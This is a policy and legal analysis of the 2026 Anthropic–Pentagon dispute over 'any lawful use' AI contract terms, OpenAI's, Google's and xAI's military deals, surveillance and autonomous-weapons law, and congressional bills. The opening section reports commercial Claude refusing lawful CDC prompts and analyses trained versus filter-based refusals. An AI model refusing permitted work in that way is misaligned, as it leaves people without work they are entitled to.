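In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an example of the problem GSA was trying to solve. The government repeatedly brought up the incident in its lawsuit with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of the commercial model but did not say whether they came from filters or from training, and the draft would have worked differently in each case.

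If a filter had blocked the prompts, the ban would have applied fairly clearly, because Anthropic had chosen to run the filter and could reconfigure it without changing the model's weights. As long as the CDC's purpose was lawful, the contractor would have been in breach until someone fixed the problem. If the CDC had bought Claude from one of Anthropic's partners, that partner would have been the contractor in breach.

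The clause might not have changed the outcome much. Anthropic fixed the problem promptly, and the court found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied. With the clause, the CDC would have had a contractual claim from the first refusal, which would have been useful against a vendor that would not cooperate. GSA's draft also required contractors to give agencies a formal channel for reporting problems and requesting changes, and the CDC seems to have needed little more than that.

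The ban would be harder to apply if Claude had learned in training to refuse the prompts. Such a refusal arguably still reflects a "discretionary policy," because a developer decides which behavior to reward in training, often by following written rules. A trained refusal can therefore carry out the company's choice just as a filter does. But a model does not look up a policy when it answers, and it may refuse requests that its developer's policy allows. Those refusals are training mistakes and are hard to describe as "based on" any policy.

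GSA did not say whether the ban covered trained refusals. Its exception for retraining made the question less important by limiting what a vendor had to do about them. A vendor can often reduce such refusals without changing the model's weights, for instance by explaining in the system prompt that the users are public health specialists. The CDC could reasonably have argued that Anthropic had to try this. It would have had a weaker case for demanding a different model, such as Claude Gov, because the license covered the AI system it had bought.

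Violations would also have been hard to prove. Gibson Dunn thought the exception pointed to a ban on inference-level refusals but warned that the practical distinction "may be thin," and Tillipman wrote that the sources of a refusal cannot always be cleanly separated. A CDC employee who received a refusal usually could not have told whether a filter or the model itself had produced it, so a vendor could have blamed training for a refusal it preferred to keep. The draft required contractors to hand over documentation of a system's decision-making on request, but only if it already existed. For systems that use reasoning or retrieval, it also required summaries of intermediate steps, and these might have revealed some filters.

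Anthropic could have retrained Claude for the CDC anyway, but under the draft's default terms the government would have owned any version customized for it, and Anthropic could not have used that version for other customers without written permission. This would have discouraged developers from volunteering to retrain their models, the one fix that GSA had decided not to require. If the system prompt did not solve the problem and Anthropic would not retrain the model, the CDC could have asked for looser ownership terms under paragraph (j) or bought a different product.

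## What other AI companies agreed to with the military

The Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic's competitors during its dispute with Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Google each accepted a version of the lawful-use term between February and April 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including those three. The term's wording is much the same in each agreement, but the accompanying limits differ. Only OpenAI has published any of its contract language.

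| Company | Date | Lawful-use wording | Where the wording comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By February 23 | "all lawful use" | Press reporting |
| OpenAI | February 27, with additions announced March 2 | "all lawful purposes" | Clauses OpenAI published |
| Google | April 27 | "any lawful government purpose" | Press reporting from an anonymous source |
| Eight companies, including these three | Announced May 1 | "lawful operational use" | Pentagon press release |

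xAI has disclosed the least. A defense official confirmed that the company had agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which also reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The company did not respond to Axios, and neither side has described any limits. Until then, Claude had been the only model available in those systems, so the deal gave the Pentagon a possible replacement four days before Anthropic's deadline. Officials also told Axios that Google and OpenAI would have to accept the same standard.

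### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day Hegseth ordered Anthropic's designation. The next day, it published what it called the relevant contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under that language, the Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes," consistent with applicable law, its operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols."

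OpenAI also announced three "red lines": no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's bans. But the clauses OpenAI published on February 28 are narrower than its red lines.

The weapons clause, for example, forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons," but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The Pentagon writes that policy, so if it stopped requiring human control over a type of weapon, the clause would no longer cover that weapon unless a law or regulation still required human control. The clause on high-stakes decisions works the same way. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute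 for Law & AI, who concluded that the Pentagon had promised only to obey the law and its own policies, and that it could change those policies whenever it liked.

The original surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and its own directives, all of which already applied to it. Listing them still has some value, because a violation would also be a breach of contract. OpenAI says it could end the contract over a breach, but it would first have to find out about the violation. The clause also bans "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities," but it is hard to identify any lawful monitoring that this rules out.

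OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms within days. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance, according to TechRadar. The wording announced on March 2 bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The Pentagon also accepted that this prohibits using "commercially acquired" personal information to deliberately track or monitor Americans.

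This addition probably restricts the government more than current law does, since agencies can legally buy such data. It covers much of what Amodei had objected to. Yet on the same day, Michael cited Anthropic's insistence on limits beyond the law as a reason to designate the company.

The Pentagon could still argue for a narrower reading of the new clause. The clause opens with "consistent with applicable laws," which might mean that it forbids only what those laws forbid, although the sentence about purchased data makes this reading hard to defend. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" better support a narrower reading, because they may allow the military to analyze information about Americans that it collected while looking for something else. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth in a July letter whether the companies' contracts permit such "incidental, non-targeted surveillance."

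OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. That assurance does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published, so it is unclear whether the contract includes it.

### Fixing the law at the date of signing

OpenAI said that its contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today," and that later changes to them would not loosen the limits on its systems. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

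Two invented clauses show why this matters:

- "The Department may use the AI system for any lawful purpose."
- "The Department may use the AI system for any lawful purpose, consistent with Directive 3000.09 as it stands today, regardless of later amendments."

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires the military to test AI before deploying it in weapons. If the Pentagon amended the directive next year to drop that requirement, and no other law required the tests, the first clause would let the military use the system in an untested weapon as soon as the amendment took effect. Under the second clause, the military would have to keep testing until the contract ended or the vendor agreed to a change.

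OpenAI's clause cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, and states that AI in autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing." OpenAI could argue that the date fixes the version that applies. But Howard and Versweyveld, who co-founded the legal company Virgil, read the sentence as a description of current policy that creates no duty. They point out that lawyers who want to fix the law at a certain date use an explicit "freezing clause," and that OpenAI published none.

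They also argue that courts judge whether an action is lawful by the law in force when it happens, not when the contract was signed. In their closest precedent, *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. The Supreme Court read that promise as a duty to obey new laws as they arose. "Applicable law" in OpenAI's contract very likely works the same way, whatever the company intended.

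Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an explicit freezing clause would bind the government, because agencies cannot bargain away Congress's power to legislate. Their argument is less convincing for OpenAI's problem, because their cases are mostly about new laws that took away something a contract had promised. In one, a railroad had given a couple free passes for life, and Congress later banned free passes. A vendor worried about looser rules wants the Pentagon to promise not to use its product in a certain way even if that use becomes legal. Such a promise takes no power from Congress, and the Pentagon had agreed to two such promises with Anthropic. A vendor can also avoid the problem by describing the forbidden use directly, much as OpenAI did for purchased data on March 2.

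### OpenAI's filters and staff

OpenAI relies at least as much on controlling the system as on the contract. It says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack," the filters and other safeguards it runs around the model. It provides the model only through the cloud and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved in the work. These limits don't depend on what the law permits, so a filter could block a lawful request.

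OpenAI says other labs reduced their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. This criticism is partly fair to Anthropic, which had broader promises than OpenAI but no way to check that they were kept. OpenAI accepted a narrower promise on weapons but says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

OpenAI also argued that cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model running on the weapon itself. That seems right for a drone that has to operate without a connection, but it is less clear for a networked system in which a model in the cloud selects targets and sends them to weapons. To prevent that use, OpenAI would have to rely on its filters, its staff and the conditional weapons clause.

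The Pentagon has a license to use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but the language OpenAI published doesn't cover what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. Nor is this resolved in the contract papers that the Pentagon released after a lawsuit by The Intercept, a news outlet. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a February 27 amendment with a section on "System Oversight," which the government redacted completely. The amendment also lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings," including combatant commands, where they help government staff set up and use the system. So at least some of the cleared staff help make the product work for the military as well as watch over its use.

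Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that in another of the released documents the Pentagon requested a version of the model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing marked this one as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon proposed the wording, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

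OpenAI said it signed mainly because potential adversaries are adopting AI, so the military needs strong AI too, and because it wanted to ease tensions between the Pentagon and the AI labs. It asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

### Google's statement of intent

Google amended an existing Pentagon contract on April 27 to cover classified work. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026), and Google said it would provide access through an API. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the contract's wording. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that the phrase "any lawful government purpose" rested on a single anonymous source. A source then confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios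 (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026), but this does not confirm the rest of the reported wording.

According to that reporting, which The Decoder summarized in *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the contract states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for," domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." Bullock said this wording makes such uses unwelcome but not a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily put a person between identifying a target and ordering fire. The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance, in which case Google has not objected to domestic mass surveillance that has enough oversight.

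Under another reported sentence, Google does not have "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making." Michael had wanted this assurance when he accused Anthropic of seeking "an approval role." Together, the two sentences let Google state its position on surveillance and weapons but give it no way to enforce that position.

Google also reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, while OpenAI says it decides how its own filters work. If both accounts are accurate, this is the most important difference between the two deals, because Google gave up control of filters that could have blocked uses its contract doesn't ban. Google's model might still refuse some requests because of its training.

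Google can still decide what to build. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. But declining a project does not restrict how the military uses a general-purpose model it already has.

On the day Google signed the deal, more than 600 of its employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to reject classified work. They argued that Google's representatives couldn't find out how the military used its models on classified systems. This objection applies to contractual bans too, since a vendor can't enforce a ban it doesn't know was violated. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that the deal seemed to have been done "in the dark," and that employees had less leverage than in 2018, when protests led Google to give up Project Maven,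 a military AI program.

Google explained the deal in general terms, telling the Washington Examiner that it was proud to join other AI and cloud companies in supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). A spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." The reported contract uses the same qualifying phrase.

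### The eight agreements announced in May

On May 1 the Pentagon announced that it would put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. The final version of its press release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The first version listed seven companies, and the Pentagon added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

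The Pentagon's press release gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and includes no contract language. The phrase lacks the "any" or "all" of the earlier deals, but the wording of a press release is weak evidence of the contract terms. The Pentagon also wrote that American leadership depends on developers who "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" in its missions. That is consistent with its objection to usage policies, but it does not show that all eight companies gave theirs up.

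Some of these companies may not have the right to license everything they supply for all lawful uses. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud services that host other developers' models, and also sell their own products. If one of them granted the Pentagon every lawful use of a model it only hosts, it could face the same problem as a reseller under GSA's March draft, because the developer might have agreed to fewer uses. Reflection's case is different because, as Warren noted, the startup had not yet publicly released any model.

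Warren asked the Pentagon for the full terms of all eight agreements by July 20. She wanted to know whether they were identical, whether OpenAI's and xAI's terms had changed since February, and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic. The last question matters because a clause like the one added to OpenAI's agreement on March 2 might have settled much of Anthropic's concern about surveillance, though not the dispute over weapons. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce every classified-network contract except OpenAI's. The papers already released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but they do not include their classified-network contracts, so the absence is weak evidence about the current terms.

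Because the military has several AI suppliers, it may be able to give a task that OpenAI's filters block to another company's model. The loosest agreement could therefore largely determine what the military can do with AI. Warren asked how the Pentagon chooses a model for each use. The Pentagon has presented having several suppliers mainly as a way to avoid depending on one vendor. On August 31, it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

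### The Pentagon's contract rules since January

Hegseth's January memorandum set a July 8 deadline for standard "any lawful use" language, but no department-wide clause had become public by that date. The Pentagon may have issued one internally, or it may be negotiating the term contract by contract. OpenAI's published terms differ from Google's reported ones, which suggests that negotiators were not working from a fixed text, at least in the spring.

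The Pentagon did issue standard AI contract language on October 20, but its purpose was to carry out the 2025 executive order on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. John Tenaglia, who oversees the Pentagon's contracting policy, sent the templates to buying offices. Harper reports that following the order's principles is mandatory. One template helps the office that needs the product choose which information to require from the vendor. The other two provide language for the solicitation and the contract.

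Before buying a language model, an office must get enough information from the contractor to judge whether the model follows the principles. Tenaglia acknowledges in the guidance that a contractor further from the developer will usually have less to provide. Harper's account doesn't cover lawful use or vendors' usage policies. The White House memorandum behind the guidance exempts national security systems, so the October templates may not apply to the classified agreements.

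The Pentagon has not publicly changed its terms for Anthropic either. Warren cited press reports that officials hoped the May agreements would push the company to drop its objections. But in September the Pentagon was replacing Claude. Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said users of Maven, the targeting platform now run by Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better." In late October, Toh and Mullins were less sure that the military had found an adequate replacement (2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

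The Pentagon's legal position has also improved since September. A federal appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from the military supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The Pentagon now has that ruling and several other suppliers, so it has less reason to accept the two bans than it did in March, when Michael told Amodei they were "very close."

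## Is the law a sufficient limit?

On February 26, 2026, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal," according to Common Dreams. Hours later, Amodei published his refusal, arguing that some mass surveillance is legal. Both were partly right, because US law restricts particular ways of getting information but has no general ban on "mass surveillance." An agency can watch millions of people without using any of the restricted methods. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous."

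### What surveillance law covers

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant for a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give a company, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police needed a warrant to get a week of a customer's location records from a phone company.

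That exception may not cover data the government buys. The Court called its decision narrow, did not address national security collection, and dealt only with records that police had demanded. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant to buy location data.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 covers wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. An agency must generally persuade a special court that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. In 2008 Congress added a program for targeting foreigners abroad without individual court orders, and agencies using it have also collected messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. FISA mostly regulates how agencies intercept or demand information, so it has little effect on what they buy on the open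 market.

A 1986 statute stops phone and internet providers from voluntarily giving the government most customer records. The law generally doesn't cover data brokers, which get their information from apps and advertisers. In April 2024 the House voted to ban agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the bill did not become law. According to Amodei, the intelligence agencies have acknowledged that these purchases raise privacy concerns.

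Military intelligence units also follow internal rules, approved by the attorney general, on collecting information about Americans. Those rules treat information that anyone can buy as "publicly available." The executive branch can tighten or loosen the rules without Congress.

### Profiles built from purchased data

Suppose a military intelligence agency buys the phone locations and browsing histories of most American adults from a broker. The agency has a language model match the two sets of records and write a profile of each person, covering where they live and work, which doctor and church they visit, whom they meet, and how they probably vote. An analyst can then ask for a list of everyone who fits a description.

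The purchase itself is probably lawful. The agency has not demanded anything from a phone company or intercepted any messages, and no federal statute clearly forbids it from buying from the broker.

If the agency stores the data, the Privacy Act of 1974 applies, which governs federal files on individuals. If the agency looks people up by name or another identifier, it has to publish a notice describing the files. It may be able to exempt classified files from some of the act's other requirements. Failing to publish the notice would be unlawful, but the agency could fix that by publishing it.

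The strongest constitutional objection is to the profiling. Courts usually treat obtaining information as the search, so examining data the government already holds usually doesn't count as another one. But in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police program that photographed the whole city from the air. Although each person was only a dot in the pictures, the court held that the police carried out a search when they used the images to reconstruct people's movements. Using a model to assemble a profile of someone from scattered records is arguably a search for the same reason. Baltimore gathered its own data, though, and a government lawyer would say that when the government buys data from a willing seller, neither the purchase nor the later analysis is a search.

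The analyst's request could also be illegal. The Privacy Act restricts the records federal agencies can keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement. A list of people who attended a protest would therefore be much riskier legally than a list of people who visited a foreign embassy. If the agency then had someone arrested or fired because of a profile, that person could challenge the decision under the ordinary rules on probable cause or due process.

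So an agency that completed the required paperwork and avoided asking about religion or politics could plausibly claim that every step was lawful. It might lose in court, but it could go ahead until a court ruled against it. Under a plain "any lawful use" term, the model's developer would have no contractual grounds to object. Anthropic's ban would have forbidden the project, and the wording OpenAI added on March 2 would probably forbid it too if the agency meant to track or monitor Americans.

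### Combining civilian records

Civilian agencies hold tax returns, benefit claims, student loan records and medical bills. The Privacy Act is also the main general limit on combining these records. It bars an agency from disclosing a person's record without their consent unless an exception applies. One exception is for a "routine use," which must be compatible with the purpose the agency collected the record for. Each agency defines and publishes its own routine uses. Other laws give some records, especially tax returns, stronger protection.

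For example, a benefits agency might want to check its claimants against another agency's employment records. For many such comparisons, Congress requires a written agreement between the agencies, and the benefits agency must verify a match before it cuts off anyone's benefits. These rules date from 1988, but they address a danger with AI, because a model can mistake two people with similar names for one person. However, the rules cover only certain kinds of matching, and a search for people to investigate may fall outside them.

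In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff from the Department of Government Efficiency see Social Security records while a Privacy Act lawsuit continued. The dispute was about who could see the records, and the same question would arise if clerks matched the records by hand.

AI makes one part of the act harder to apply. Many of the act's protections cover only records that an agency retrieves by a name or identifier. If an official asks a model to find "people who seem to be hiding income" in a large pool of documents, the official hasn't searched for anyone by name, even though the model returns a list of names. A court might well decide that the act applies, but Congress did not write it with this kind of search in mind. GSA's March draft would have prevented a vendor from using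 its own policy to refuse the request if the purpose was lawful.

### Weapons that select their own targets

No US statute or treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, but the laws of war apply to them as they do to any weapon. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These duties are binding whatever an AI contract allows, but they do not specify how much a commander may rely on a machine to carry them out.

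A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires countries to review the legality of new weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) explains. The United States never ratified the addition, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, the official in charge said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

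The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." A language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is probably not a weapon system, so the directive's testing rules may never apply to it.

A deputy secretary approved the 2023 directive, and the Pentagon can replace it without Congress. It is already doing so on the president's orders. Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, giving Hegseth until September 3 to update the directive. The new version is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command." Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the signing, worried that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or weaken human judgment over the use of force.

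Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July that the pending revision could tighten the directive's definitions rather than loosen them, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

### Who should set the limits

The main argument for the term is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Toh and Mullins quote Emil Michael as saying that the military's rules could not be left "in the hands of one private company." People who like Anthropic's two bans might not like another vendor's. A Lawfare article arguing that Congress should settle these questions gives the hypothetical example of a future president whose AI supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

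Amodei's answer was that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. He accepted that private companies do not make military decisions, and a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose does not stop the government from pursuing it by other means. This answer is convincing only if there are other suppliers. In February the Pentagon had few for its classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal did constrain it, but by May the Pentagon had several.

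Another weakness of the democratic argument is that the Pentagon is only one part of the elected government, and Congress never voted on the "any lawful use" term. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argued that lawmakers should set the guardrails, while stressing that the government already operates under constitutional and statutory limits when it monitors Americans. If voters are meant to decide, a public statute serves that aim better than a company's usage policy or a contract that few people have read.

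Michael's second, practical concern was that a supplier with its own rules might interfere during an operation, when there's no time to find another. Trump's June memorandum addresses this by requiring national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year.

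CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* took this to cover companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The wording is a little narrower and mainly concerns a company's ability to stop or alter a system. Anthropic's usage policy gave it no such ability, so the wording fits OpenAI's filters better. If those filters can block a lawful request, OpenAI arguably has the power to "prevent use" that the memorandum tells agencies to eliminate, even though its contract allows all lawful purposes.

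Removing usage policies also does little to reduce the military's broader dependence on its suppliers. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns Maven, the targeting platform, and licenses it to the military, even though taxpayers funded its development. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee AI, starting with the data that models use. That would take years and cost more at first, but it would give the military control that a contract term cannot provide.

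Defenders of the term can also point out that vendors change their usage policies. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. A company may loosen its policy for profit or tighten it after a staff protest. That is a good reason for the public not to rely on vendors for protection, but a weaker reason for the Pentagon to reject a negotiated ban, because a contract can prevent either side from changing the ban alone. The Pentagon can also change its own directives as easily as a vendor can change its policy.

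### Where the law may fall short

The objection to relying on the law is most persuasive for surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic wrote in an email to the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address." Surveillance used to be limited partly by practical constraints. An agency could buy location records for a whole city, but it could not afford to have analysts study every resident. Once a model can do that work cheaply, the agency can use the same records to study everyone. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

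The *Lawfare* article on Congress's role, however, notes that AI analysis of public information might be just what intelligence agencies need to identify real threats. Courts can also adapt old rules, as the Supreme Court did in *Carpenter*, but this takes years, and *Carpenter* came decades after the rulings it limited. A vendor's ban is a useful stopgap because it can apply from the first day of a contract, though it protects people only from agencies that use that vendor's model.

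A more general problem is that the government decides, at least at first, what the law allows it to do. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls it "the first and often only interpreter in the moment." Agencies have to interpret the law every day, and a company's lawyers would not be neutral either. Anthropic's bans would also have needed interpreting, because "mass" and "fully autonomous" are vague, but under those bans the Pentagon would have had to consider an interpretation other than its own.

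Trump's memorandum shows how little a promise to obey the law can add. It forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities," which were already illegal. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) said the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional and privacy rights. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for following the rules, but nobody outside the government can sue to enforce it.

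Secrecy makes a court challenge less likely. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the 2008 FISA program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their messages. Someone profiled with purchased data would have the same problem. Some oversight remains, because Congress's intelligence committees and the agencies' inspectors general can see classified programs. The FISA court also oversees intelligence wiretaps, and prosecutors must notify defendants when they use evidence from FISA surveillance. Those two safeguards generally don't apply to data an agency bought.

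The last objection is that a lawful use can still be beyond what a model can do well. This was Amodei's main point about weapons. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, so he did not want a permanent ban. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The tests are old and involved recognizing objects in images, so they are weak evidence of how accurate today's models are. They are more useful as evidence that a system can fail badly when conditions change.

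Having a person approve each strike helps less when there are many strikes. In a sworn declaration in June, the Pentagon's AI chief said a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used in the Iran war to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours." That averages about one target every three minutes. Many officers presumably worked in parallel, and the declaration doesn't show how closely they checked each target. But people under time pressure tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, and the law sets no minimum time for a review.

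The Pentagon could reply that it can be careful without a vendor's restrictions. The laws of war already require precautions, and the directive requires testing for weapons. A developer knows its model's weaknesses best, but it can explain them without banning a use, and the military can then test the model in conditions the developer never sees. That division of work is reasonable if the testing happens, but the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

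### The case against setting policy by contract

Tillipman argues that procurement law cannot settle questions about surveillance and lethal force, so both sides are wrong to fight over them in contracts. She calls the current approach "regulation by contract." A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it in private or announce changes on social media after a public backlash, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did in March.

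Contracts are also hard to enforce against the government. If a vendor with an ordinary federal contract finds that an agency is using its model for something the contract forbids, it must usually keep working while it pursues a claim. If it wins, months or years later, it usually gets money. Many military AI deals are reportedly "other transaction agreements," like the one Anthropic signed in 2025. The standard disputes process does not cover these, so the vendor has only the remedies it negotiated.

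A vendor with a right to terminate could withdraw its product, but only after the forbidden use had happened. Tillipman doubts that the government would let a vendor leave if the military depended on the model. She cites a *Washington Post* report that officials were prepared to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it.

She thinks technical controls are more promising, because a filter can block a use before it happens. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them." If OpenAI can keep the filters only because the Pentagon tolerates them, they depend on the company's bargaining position. Altman also expected a competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

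The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, published an article with a more favorable view of procurement, in which a government can turn legal and policy goals into technical requirements and so influence how companies design military AI before anyone uses it. This view is compatible with much of Tillipman's argument, because a buyer that demands audit logs or a way to shut a system down is using its purchasing power to carry out a policy. Tillipman objects to having no settled policy and letting each vendor negotiate one.

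Contract terms can also have effects well beyond the contract. The Pentagon buys more technology than any other federal agency, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) noted that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules outside the military. GSA's March draft was an early sign of this.

### Bills in Congress

Senators introduced at least six bills on military AI between March and June 2026. Just Security compared them.

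| Bill | Sponsors | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Bans certain uses; requires AI systems that use force to make no more errors than trained human operators |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Sets up oversight of military AI; sends uncertain outputs to a person for review |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Requires a clear chain of command and tests with a realistic civilian presence |
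| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Requires certification and testing of autonomous weapons |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Requires designs and training that keep commanders in control |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | Orders a study of how AI affects the skills and judgment of military personnel |

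The sponsors, all Democrats except Tom Cotton, are not trying to keep AI out of the military. A summary of Senator Slotkin's bill from her office, *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), begins by urging the Pentagon to field AI "at speed and at scale." Nearly all the bills rely on human control as a safeguard, but Just Security found that none fully defines what makes that control meaningful. For example, they do not specify how much time or information an officer needs before approving a target.

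The National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress passes each year, is the most likely way for any of this to become law. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9 on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the AI provisions largely follow the Coons-Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

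The committee's text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that people must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system must record how it selected targets. The text would also write the existing weapons review into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid AI to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorses the Pentagon's adoption of lethal autonomous weapons.

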